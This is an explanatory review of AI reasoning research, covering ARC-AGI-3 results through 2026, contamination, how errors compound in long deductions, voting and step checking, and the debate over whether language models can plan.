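An agent that takes twice as many moves as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels have more weight. In a five-level game, level 1 counts for 1/15 of the score and level 5 for 5/15, so an agent that matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. (The paper gives 115% as the maximum level score, but its formula allows 132%. A cap of 100% on each game limits the effect.) Only moves count, so the time an agent spends thinking between them doesn't affect its score.

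To set a human baseline, the Foundation had ten members of the public try each candidate game. It kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level the first time they played. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that every game met this standard, not that a typical person could finish them all. The baseline for each level is roughly the median number of moves among the people who completed it, so it excludes those who gave up. Altogether, 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, with a median of 7.4 minutes per attempt.

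### From below 1% to 100%

At the launch in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. By December, the best score was 81.2% in the standard setup and 100% in a setup that keeps a model's earlier reasoning available between moves. The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December figures come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Date of result | Standard setup | Earlier reasoning kept |
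|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | September 2026 | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | – |

In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other setup preserves its internal reasoning and condenses the history when it gets too long. Switching to the second setup raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 36 percentage points at maximum effort and by 45 points two effort settings lower, where it went from 54.8% to 99.9%. The model is the same in both setups, so most of its shortfall in the standard one comes from losing track of what it had worked out rather than from being unable to work it out.

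The same problem had already lowered scores before GPT-6. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had solved more than the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when the setup retained its earlier reasoning and condensed the history. Some of the near-zero scores of spring 2026 therefore reflected the setup as well as the models.

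GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median human on 96% of levels, but it cost much more per game. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $18,800 for the 55 games in the private set used to test commercial models, or roughly $340 per game. The human testers received $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved.

Researchers disagree about what made the games hard for earlier systems. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that the bottleneck is perception, because a model has to recognise objects in a picture it receives as thousands of numbers. The Foundation argues that perception is not the bottleneck, citing an experiment with Claude Opus 4.6. The model scored 0% on a version of one game, and 97.1% once researchers at Duke University had given it software with a suitable strategy for handling its history. It could evidently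 read the grid well enough to win that game. But the Duke software also let the model run code on the frames, which may have helped with perception, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the two explanations.

Systems that run offline on limited hardware have improved too. In the Foundation's annual competition, the winning private score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. On ARC-AGI-3, the winner reached 72.56%, and the $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed. Faisal reports that the Foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require coming up with new ideas rather than applying known ones.

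### Why the familiar version wins

One proposed cause is that language models learn to predict text, so they do better when a task, its input or its answer is common in text (McCoy et al., *Embers of Autoregression*, 2023). GPT-4 decoded the same simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sequence of words and 13% when it was an unlikely one.

A simplified calculation shows how this could produce the errors on altered tasks. Suppose the wording of a changed riddle favours the new answer by 10 to 1, but the old answer is 50 times as common in the training text. If the model multiplies these odds, as Bayes' rule does, the old answer is still favoured by 5 to 1. Clearer wording or more examples would strengthen the evidence for the new answer, and written reasoning can do the same by restating the changed condition just before the conclusion.

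Wu and colleagues' results fit this account. All four of their models did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, although 9 and 11 are closer to 10. GPT-4 was best at placing chords on a retuned guitar when the tuning was "drop D", a popular alternative. When the researchers changed the compass directions on a map, swapping north and south usually hurt performance least, perhaps because some plotting software draws its vertical axis upside down.

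Another possible cause is shortcut learning, in which a model may learn a cue that usually accompanies the right answer instead of the procedure that produces it. In logic exercises, conclusions that follow from the premises are often also true, so judging whether the conclusion is true works much of the time. Wu and colleagues asked models whether a conclusion followed from given premises, and separately whether each statement was true. The models were more often right when the premises were true, and when the correct verdict on the argument matched the truth of its conclusion, though neither condition should matter to a system that checks only the logic.

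Contamination can also make old scores look like generalisation. ARC-AGI-1's unique tasks and hidden test set were expected to rule out memorisation. However, a developer can have a model generate similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. A hidden puzzle then resembles something in the training data even though nobody leaked it. The ARC Prize Foundation believes this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not developers intended it. Its evidence is that Gemini 3 Deep Think, given a puzzle as plain integers, referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC uses those colours for those numbers, but the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor ARC.

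That slip is good evidence that the training data contained ARC puzzles, but it doesn't show how many points they added. The same uncertainty applies to ARC-AGI-3. The Foundation deliberately made the private games different from the public ones and tries to test models without special preparation. But outsiders cannot check whether a developer trained its model on thousands of similar games it made itself. A rise from 0.5% to 62.7% in less than six months could come from such training, from better general abilities or from both.

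### Telling memory from skill

The pattern of a model's errors can help show whether it remembered or worked out its answers, which a high score alone can't establish. If a model adds 27 and 35 in base 9 and answers 62, it has probably used base 10. If it answers 53, it has probably forgotten to carry. Only the first error suggests that the model used a familiar rule instead of the stated one. *MatheMagic* therefore counts answers that match normal arithmetic and compares their number with chance.

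Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4's accuracy fell much more slowly in base 10 than in other bases as sums grew from two digits to four. They interpret this as a sign of memorisation, since recalling a stored answer doesn't get harder with each extra step. But a model that used a general procedure, and had practised it more in base 10, would also make fewer errors per step in that base, so this pattern is weaker evidence than the wrong answers themselves.

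*Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* (2025) estimates how strongly memorised patterns influence each token of a model's written reasoning. The influence was greater in applied mathematics and formula calculation than in counting and capitalising words. A model that writes out long reasoning on a hard problem may therefore still be relying on memorised patterns.

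The most decisive experiment would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with base-9 sums in its training data and one without, and test both on base 9. If the second model did equally well after reading the rule, it would have a transferable skill. This is affordable for small models but not for the largest ones. For those, the best substitute is to use new tasks that differ from anything public, test people to check that the altered tasks are no harder than the originals, and record how quickly the model improves with experience. ARC-AGI-3 provides much of this, though doubt remains about what was in the models' training data.

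### Learning from examples and from the task itself

The simplest way to help a model adapt is to put worked examples in the prompt. This changes no weights, and its effect ends with the conversation. In base-9, base-11 and base-16 addition, giving GPT-4 up to 16 examples narrowed the gap with its base-10 performance, but the gains levelled off and a substantial gap remained. A single example made results worse in bases 11 and 16. Wu and colleagues suspect this was because these bases use letters as digits.

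Test-time training goes further and updates the model's weights on the task at hand. For a grid puzzle with three example pairs, a system can hide one pair, train a copy of the model to predict it from the other two, and repeat this with each pair and with rotated or recoloured versions. It then answers the real question with the adjusted copy. This method reached 53.5% on the private ARC-AGI-1 test in 2024, whereas the 2020 winner reached about 20% by searching through hand-written operations. The two systems differ in many other ways, so not all of the gain is due to test-time training. The 24% on ARC-AGI-2 in 2025 came from a model with 4 billion weights that combined the method with artificially generated puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports a cost of $0.20 per task.

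Such systems do not need a large language model. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small model that starts with random weights and trains for an hour and a half on the available puzzles, including the example pairs of the test puzzles but not their answers. It solved 44% of the public ARC-AGI-1 test puzzles but only 7% of ARC-AGI-2, so the approach achieves much less when a rule takes several steps.

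By 2026, an agent could adapt as well by keeping good notes as by changing its weights. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that tries a few moves at a time and records confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts in files. It scored 75.56% on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard without training on the test games. Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices together, so it is unclear how much the notes contributed.

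### Keeping up with a changing world

When a fact has changed, the usual remedy is retrieval, in which software searches the web or a database and adds the results to the prompt before the model answers. A search for the valley line would bring up the closure notice, and the operator can correct the notice without anyone retraining the model. Retrieval works only if the model or its software runs a search when one is needed, the search finds a current page, and the model follows that page when it conflicts with what it learned in training. The experiments with altered arithmetic suggest that the last step can fail in weaker models even when the new information is in the prompt.

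In continual learning, developers keep training a model on newer material so that it retains new knowledge. The updates change weights that also store older knowledge and skills, so the model may lose some of them. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Mixing old training material with the new reduces forgetting but makes each update more expensive.

Agents can instead store lessons from earlier tasks as text and reread them later. This avoids damaging the model's weights, but an old lesson can be wrong for a new task. In results reported in *COUNTERMEM* (2026), an earlier method of this kind, ExpeL, raised the open model gpt-oss-120b's coding score from 48.7 to 56.5 but lowered its score for writing database queries from 26.8 to 17.2. *COUNTERMEM* therefore also tests its own method on requests that resemble earlier ones but for which the earlier correction is wrong.

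Developers can also prepare a model for change by training it in many different environments, so that it has to work out which rules apply in each. Whether the model then adapts to a new environment depends on how much that environment differs from the training ones. The Duke software that took Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game left it at 0% on another. People wrote that software's strategy, but training also risks fitting only the cases it covers. A fair test would leave whole types of environment out of training, such as every game that involves gravity, and measure how many moves the model needs on its first attempt at one.

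## Deduction over many steps and how errors build up

An agent that has worked out a game's rules still has to apply them correctly on every move, and one mistake can spoil every later move. Proofs, long calculations and logic puzzles have the same structure. Each is a deduction, a chain of steps where every step must follow from what the solver has already established.

A deduction's length is its number of steps, its branching is the number of permitted next steps at each point, and its state is the information the solver has to keep correct along the way. The Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle often used in this research, starts with a stack of disks on one of three pegs, with the largest disk at the bottom. The solver has to move the stack to another peg one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The state is the position of every disk. The shortest solution for N disks takes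 2^N − 1 moves, so three disks need 7 moves and ten need 1,023. But at most three moves are legal at any point, and a simple rule gives the right one.

River Crossing has shorter solutions that are harder to find. Three actors and their three agents have to cross in a boat that holds two people, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. This takes only 11 crossings, but it isn't obvious who should row next, so the solver has to search, trying possible steps and abandoning those that lead nowhere. Someone who already knows the steps only has to carry them out. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) argues that the number of available actions, the growth in solution length and how local the moves are all limit how well a model can learn such puzzles.

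A benchmark that grades only the final answer can't distinguish a failure of search from a failure of execution. It also gives full credit for a right answer reached through invalid steps.

### The compounding argument

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p. If the steps are independent and the model never repairs an error, the probability of n correct steps in a row is p^n. The chance of success falls to s after

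n = ln s / ln p

steps. At 99% accuracy per step, the odds of a perfect run are even at 69 steps. At 99.9% they are even at 693 steps, and at 99.99% at 6,931. Over 1,000 steps, a model with 99% accuracy would succeed about once in 23,000 tries. The computer scientist Yann LeCun used reasoning of this kind in 2023, on a slide that called models that write one token at a time "doomed".

By the same formula, raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% lets a model finish tasks ten times as long, even though the gain looks tiny on a benchmark of short questions. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that short benchmarks therefore understate progress.

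All three premises are doubtful. If errors cluster in certain tasks, average accuracy per step is a poor predictor of how many long tasks a model completes. Suppose a model makes no errors on half of its tasks and errs on 2% of steps in the other half. Its accuracy per step also averages 99%, but it completes about half of all 500-step tasks, whereas the formula gives 0.7%. Accuracy may also change as the text gets longer, and a model may correct its own mistakes.

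### Long execution with the plan supplied

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning, so that it measures execution alone. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn the user names one word, and the model adds its number to a running total. Most of the open models they tested were almost always right on the first turn. But when the best of them, Qwen3-32B, answered without written reasoning, its chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns.

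Accuracy on each turn also fell as the conversation went on. The researchers suspected that the models' own mistakes were part of the cause, so they rewrote the earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors and measured accuracy on turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. Very large models were nearly perfect after an error-free history but did worse as the share of errors rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. A plausible explanation is that models trained to continue text in the most likely way will continue a text full of errors with more errors.

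So the simple formula overestimated how well these models would do. However, Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning before each answer stayed just as accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong. Asking models not trained to reason this way to check their work did not fully solve the problem, but removing the earlier turns from the prompt helped.

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even models with hundreds of billions of weights managed no more than about six. With written reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If GPT-5 made errors at a constant rate and never corrected them, its result would imply about one error in 9,750 additions. Real tasks offer many more possible actions than adding the next number, so these figures don't apply to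 them directly.

### What repair does to the formula

A small change to the calculation shows how much depends on repair. Let ε be the chance of an error when everything so far is correct, and c the chance that a step brings a mistaken chain back to the correct state. The probability s_n of being correct after n steps is then

s_n = (1 − ε) × s_{n−1} + c × (1 − s_{n−1})

and it settles at c / (c + ε) instead of falling to zero. With an error rate of 1% and no repair, success eventually disappears. If each step also has a 1% chance of repairing an earlier error, success levels off at 50%, and with a 9% chance it levels off at 90%, however long the task.

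This is a simplified form of a result that *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) used to argue that success must decay quickly. The paper assumed that c is tiny, because a wrong intermediate number leads to the right product only by luck. That was reasonable for the models of 2023, which mostly wrote their solutions straight through. But c can be much larger for a reasoning model that rereads its work and restarts calculations. The decay is therefore not inevitable, and how far it goes depends on how often a model finds its own errors.

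The paper's experiments covered multiplication, logic puzzles and a problem about choosing numbers from a list. GPT-4 correctly multiplied two three-digit numbers only 59% of the time. The researchers then trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones, even when the training examples included every intermediate step. Correct answers also tended to use partial calculations that appeared more often in the training data. The researchers concluded that the models were matching patterns instead of learning the procedure. This is good evidence about GPT-3 trained on worked examples, but not about later models trained with reinforcement learning to reach right answers.

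### Right answers from faulty steps

Dziri and colleagues also compared each intermediate result with the correct one. In one setting, where models multiplied four-digit by two-digit numbers, 82.3% of the correct final answers came with at least one error in the working. The researchers suspect the models had memorised some of the products.

Newer models still do this, though less often. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) collected numbered solutions to 79 hard physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 154 solutions with a correct final answer, 24 (16%) contained a false step. This share is approximate because finding false steps takes judgment. The physicists and language models that independently labelled the solutions agreed only 79% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, and the lead author settled the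 label for 16 of the 24. Even so, the result means that accuracy on hard questions overstates how often a model's argument is sound.

### Graded logic puzzles

A logic grid puzzle may require a lot of search, unlike adding up a list. Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025) generated 1,000 of these puzzles for *ZebraLogic*. Each puzzle has N houses in a row, whose residents differ in M attributes, such as name, drink and hobby. Together, clues such as "the cook lives directly left of the milk drinker" allow exactly one arrangement. There are (N!)^M ways to fill the grid, from 4 for two houses with two attributes to more than 10^17 for six houses with six.

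A puzzle with many possible grids can still be easy, because one good clue may rule out most of them. The researchers therefore also ran Z3, a program that solves logical constraints, and counted its conflicts, which are the points where it hit a contradiction and had to back up. A puzzle with no conflicts usually needs only straightforward deduction. The table shows the percentage of puzzles that models solved completely, grouped by the number of possible grids.

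| Model and method | Under 10³ | 10³ to 10⁶ | 10⁶ to 10¹⁰ | Over 10¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 97.2 | 92.1 | 78.0 | 42.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.4 | 95.7 | 73.5 | 28.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.7 | 28.9 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o, one try | 80.0 | 19.6 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4o, most common answer of 32 | 84.1 | 34.3 | 7.0 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4o, any of 128 tries correct | 99.7 | 92.9 | 49.0 | 7.0 |

The first two are reasoning models, and their lead grows with the size of the puzzle. The scores for o1 are slightly inflated because the researchers ran it three times and kept the best result. GPT-4o often produced the right grid at least once in 128 tries, but its most common answer was usually wrong, so voting helped little. Asking GPT-4o to look for mistakes in its answer raised its overall score only from 31.7% to 33.0%, and asking again lowered it to 32.1%.

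Lin and colleagues call the decline a "curse of complexity" that persists even with larger models and more computation. The decline still occurs, but it now sets in at larger puzzle sizes. On puzzles with 10⁶ to 10¹⁰ possibilities, where o1 had scored 78%, *MultiZebraLogic* (2025) cites a score of 88% for o3-mini, a later and smaller reasoning model. On the paper's own puzzles, with four houses, five attributes and five irrelevant clues, o3-mini scored only 42%. The paper attributes the whole difference to the irrelevant clues, but it measured their effect as 15 ± 7 points, which is too small to explain a 46-point gap. By late 2026 researchers wanted larger puzzles, and *From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (2026) uses a set that starts above ZebraLogic's largest size class.

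### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), a paper from Apple, makes the best-known claim that reasoning models fail once problems become complex enough. It tested o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on four puzzles of increasing size, including the Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing, and used a simulator to check every move. On small puzzles, models without written reasoning did about as well as reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles the reasoning models did better, but beyond a certain size every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero. Near that size the reasoning models also began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left.

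Putting the solution procedure in the prompt didn't help. Models that only had to follow it still failed at about the same puzzle size, on the Tower of Hanoi and on a puzzle about swapping rows of checkers. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lack a general ability to solve problems and have trouble following exact steps.

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the experiment. (He credits Claude Opus with most of the writing.) He argued that at about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for only 12 or 13 disks in the Tower of Hanoi, and one model wrote that it was stopping to avoid making the answer too long. He also pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a three-person boat, so the original study had marked models wrong for not solving impossible puzzles. When Lawsen asked several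 models for a short program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, their programs were highly accurate, though he ran too few trials for a precise figure.

Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible cases and the largest towers in a revised version. They replied that the models went wrong long before they ran out of space. With eight disks, which take 255 moves, the first wrong move typically came around move 40. DeepSeek-R1 still failed at eight disks when it always chose the most likely token, so random sampling wasn't the main cause either. They consider the program weak evidence of reasoning, because standard solutions to the puzzle are probably in the training data.

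An independent replication supports each side on a different puzzle. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, which removes the problem of output length. The model still began to fail the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks. But when they used only solvable versions of River Crossing, it solved the puzzle for 100 pairs with a boat for four. That version takes 197 crossings but is easy, because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others over one pair at a time. The model had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of crossings work. It had little trouble with the 11-crossing puzzle that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed to solve.

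The results still show that reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably execute a few hundred simple moves in one long answer, even when given the procedure. This is a failure of execution, as Sinha and colleagues argue, and it doesn't establish that the models were unable to find a solution. A constant error rate doesn't explain the failure either. If the rate were such that the first mistake typically came at move 40, a model would complete the 31 moves for five disks only about 58% of the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on that puzzle. Results on a few models and four puzzles don't establish the larger claim that reasoning models face a fundamental barrier.

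### Fixed depth and written steps

Transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, have a proven limit on sequential calculation, but it applies only to the computation of a single token. They compute each token by passing numbers through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer works on the output of the one below, so the number of layers caps how many calculations can depend on one another. The network can still do many calculations in parallel. For example, it could add 100 numbers in seven rounds by adding them in pairs, then adding the sums in pairs, and so on. But some calculations seem to have no such shortcut, such as following an arbitrary computer program in which each result determines the next instruction.

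In 2023, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that one pass through a transformer with limited numerical precision can solve only problems that can be solved by circuits whose number of layers stays fixed as the input grows. A transformer can solve more problems if it writes out intermediate steps, because each new token becomes input to the next pass, which continues the calculation. If the number of steps can grow polynomially with the length of the input, a transformer can in principle solve any problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

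These theorems are about what some choice of weights could compute, not whether training finds those weights or how often the resulting model makes a mistake. They also don't explain most of the failures described above. Dziri and colleagues note that a transformer could in theory perform all the tasks they tested, and Sinha and colleagues make the same point about their sums. Song and colleagues define fundamental failures as those intrinsic to a model's architecture. The depth limit on a single pass fits that definition, but the failure at eight disks was a failure of particular trained models.

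Even when a model writes out its steps, it may still need a lot of search to solve a logic grid puzzle. These puzzles are NP-complete, which means they belong to a class of problems for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, so the amount of reasoning may have to grow exponentially with the size of the puzzle. Lin and colleagues found that o1-preview, an early version of o1, wrote about 400 reasoning tokens for each Z3 conflict on easier puzzles. Above 30 conflicts the amount levelled off, and the model may have stopped searching too soon.

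### A million steps with voting

If long answers go wrong because errors accumulate in the text, one remedy is to give every step its own prompt. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues did this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) for the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each prompt contained the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, but not the full history of moves. The model returned one move and the new position, which went into the next prompt. As the number of disks grew, the model's accuracy per move stayed about the same.

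That alone would not be enough, since an error rate of one in a thousand would ruin a million moves. The software therefore put the same question to the model repeatedly until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

With p = 99.9%, a lead of two votes gives a 35% chance of getting all the moves right, and a lead of three raises that to 99.9%. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long tasks remain feasible. With a lead of three, GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without built-in reasoning, completed the puzzle without an error.

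Voting works only if errors are mostly independent, and these were nearly independent. When the researchers sampled 10,000 moves twice, the model never got the same move wrong both times. In the full run, however, a few moves had much higher error rates for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. The software also discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, which reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. Very long answers were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with roughly 0.1% for shorter ones.

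Whether voting helps also depends on how much of the task each vote covers. GPT-4o gained little from voting on whole logic puzzles because most of its complete answers were wrong. Voting on single steps can succeed where the right step is more likely than any particular wrong one. Someone also has to divide the task into such steps. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy themselves, so their experiment shows that a system built on a weak model can execute a million steps, but provides almost no evidence about search. They report promising early results with a version that divides up large multiplications by itself.

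### Checking the steps

A reliable checker helps even more than voting. If software can detect every bad step and have the model retry it, a step that succeeds with probability p takes 1/p tries on average. A thousand steps at 99% then take about 1,010 tries, instead of about 23,000 attempts at the whole chain. This assumes that each valid step also makes progress. A legal move in a puzzle can still lead to a dead end, and a checker that tests only single steps won't detect that.

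Language models cannot yet reliably check hard arguments. Yeadon and colleagues had eight models, from Qwen3-32B to Claude Fable 5, look for errors in the physics solutions. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of flawed solutions a checker flags and the share of sound solutions it passes. The models averaged 63.7%, where 50% is chance. Telling them the correct answer raised this to 79.6%, partly because they flagged more of the solutions with wrong answers. But they showed no sign of getting better at flagging the 24 solutions that reached the right answer through a false step.

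Conventional programs are more dependable where they can represent the problem. *SymStep* (2026) describes a system that checks each step of a model's deduction symbolically. The system maintained high accuracy on logic grid puzzles where direct answers and ordinary written reasoning failed, but the test had only 35 puzzles, none larger than three houses with four attributes. In *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (2025), models instead translated the clues into code and left the search to a solver. On most of the harder puzzle sizes, even CodeLlama-13B, a small model, did better this way than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did with written reasoning. Translation is the weak point, because if the model misreads a clue, the solver will solve the wrong puzzle.

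Proof checkers such as Lean apply the same idea to mathematics. The author writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a program accepts the proof only if every inference follows from the rules. A model can then propose a proof, receive the error messages and try again. This makes repair routine, so c in the formula above is no longer tiny.

Kelly and colleagues list AI-assisted, computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem among the achievements of 2026. This progress is strong evidence against one version of the compounding argument, that errors must ruin every long deduction a language model helps to write, because a formal proof fails if a single inference is invalid. But an accepted proof doesn't include the attempts that the checker rejected, so it can't be used to measure how often the model errs. The checker also can't confirm that the formal theorem means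 what its author intended, and most long tasks outside mathematics and programming have no comparable check.

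## Planning: finding a sequence of actions that reaches a goal

Formally stated planning problems do have such a check, because a program can replay the proposed actions and test each one. The hard part is finding actions that pass. A planning problem consists of an initial state, a goal and a list of possible actions. A state is the set of facts that are true at one moment, for example that a truck is in Paris and a parcel is on board. Each action has preconditions, the facts that must be true before the action can happen, and effects, the facts it adds or deletes. Driving from Paris to Lyon requires the truck to be in Paris and a road to connect the two cities. It adds the fact that the truck is in Lyon and deletes the fact that it is in Paris.

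In symbols, an action a is possible in a state s if s contains all of a's preconditions. Taking it produces the state

s′ = (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a)

where del(a) contains the facts that a deletes and add(a) the facts that it adds. A plan is a sequence of actions. It is valid if every action is possible when its turn comes and the final state contains every fact in the goal, so one false precondition makes the whole plan invalid.

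Researchers usually write such problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A domain file defines the types of facts and actions, and a task file lists the objects, the initial state and the goal. Here is the action of stacking one block on another in Blocksworld, a standard test problem in which a hand moves blocks around on a table:

```
(:action stack
  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (holding ?x) (clear ?y))
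  :effect (and (on ?x ?y) (clear ?x) (handempty)
               (not (holding ?x)) (not (clear ?y))))
```

The names with question marks stand for any two blocks. The hand must be holding x, and y must be clear, meaning nothing is on top of it.

Many applications need only a valid plan, and researchers call the task of finding one satisficing planning. Optimal planning, which means finding a shortest plan, can be much harder. In Blocksworld, a planner can reach any arrangement by putting all the blocks on the table and then building the required towers from the bottom up, which takes at most four actions per block. But no known method finds a shortest plan quickly in every case.

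### Three blocks and two subgoals

Suppose block C is on block A, and A and B are on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. The obvious approach is to achieve one part of the goal and then the other.

If the hand starts with A on B, it takes C off A, puts C on the table and stacks A on B. It now has to put B on C, but B isn't clear, because A is on it. If it starts with B on C, it can do that at once, but then A is at the bottom of a tower with C and B on top. Either way, the second subgoal requires undoing the first. Researchers call this the Sussman anomaly, after the computer scientist Gerald Sussman. A good plan has to switch between the two subgoals:

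| Step | Action | Preconditions, all true at this point | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Take C off A | C is on A, C is clear, the hand is empty | The hand holds C and A is clear |
| 2 | Put C on the table | The hand holds C | C is on the table and clear, the hand is empty |
| 3 | Pick up B | B is on the table, B is clear, the hand is empty | The hand holds B |
| 4 | Stack B on C | The hand holds B, C is clear | B is on C and clear, the hand is empty |
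| 5 | Pick up A | A is on the table, A is clear, the hand is empty | The hand holds A |
| 6 | Stack A on B | The hand holds A, B is clear | A is on B, the hand is empty |

The minimum is six actions, since all three blocks have to move and each move takes two actions. A solver that stacked A on B too early could still put A back on the table and finish in ten actions, which is valid but not optimal. If it left A on B and continued with "pick up B", the plan would be invalid.

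### The case that language models cannot plan

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024), from a group at Arizona State University, makes the best-known argument that language models cannot plan. The argument is based on three findings: models rarely wrote valid plans, failed almost completely when the names in a problem changed, and could not reliably tell valid plans from invalid ones.

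The scores come from PlanBench, a benchmark that the group released in 2022. Its most widely used part has 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, which take 2 to 16 actions to solve. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-4 solved 34% of them when the prompt included a worked example. It solved 14% of a set of logistics problems about delivering parcels. Training GPT-3 on 1,000 solved Blocksworld problems raised its score only to 20%. People did much better on the same kind of problem.

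The second finding comes from obfuscation, which replaces the meaningful names in a problem but keeps its structure. Mystery Blocksworld uses misleading words for the actions and facts, and another version uses random strings. The same plans still work once translated, and the change does not affect a classical planner, a search program that treats names as arbitrary labels. *PlanBench* (2022) reports that GPT-4's success rate fell to 4.3% with misleading words and 2% with random strings. The researchers inferred that the model was retrieving plans that resembled its training text instead of working them out.

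In two studies, language models often misjudged whether a plan was valid, although checking a plan should be easier than finding one because it only requires replaying the actions. In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (2023), one model wrote Blocksworld plans and another checked them, until the checker approved a plan or 15 rounds had passed. Of the 100 final plans, 45 were invalid, and the checker had approved 38 (84%) of those. That percentage overstates how often the checker missed an error, because most plans it rejected were rewritten and so were not among the final 100. But 38 of the 92 plans it approved were invalid. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) reports the opposite error on Mystery Blocksworld, where a model accepted only 3 of 100 correct plans.

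Kambhampati and colleagues also explain why other researchers had reported success. A model can list the usual steps of organising a wedding, and readers who don't have to carry them out may accept the list as a plan. An executable plan must also handle actions that interfere with each other, like the moves in the three-block problem. When the group changed the rules to remove such interactions, models did better.

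### What changed in late 2024

The first finding stopped holding for the strongest models in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reports that o1-preview solved 97.8% of the 600 Blocksworld problems, while the best model without built-in reasoning, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6%. On Mystery Blocksworld, o1-preview scored 52.8% and none of the ordinary models reached 5%. It still solved 37.3% when the problems used newly generated random strings as names, which it could not have seen in training. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports that o1-preview solved 94% of the problems in a second domain and 52% of the obfuscated ones.

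Larger problems remained difficult for o1-preview, which solved only 23.6% of 110 Blocksworld problems that required at least 20 actions. Valmeekam and colleagues also made 100 problems unsolvable by adding a contradictory goal. The model correctly identified 27 as unsolvable and wrote full plans for 54. Running o1-preview cost about $42 per 100 problems, whereas the classical planner Fast Downward solved all of the original 600 on a personal computer in about a quarter of a second each.

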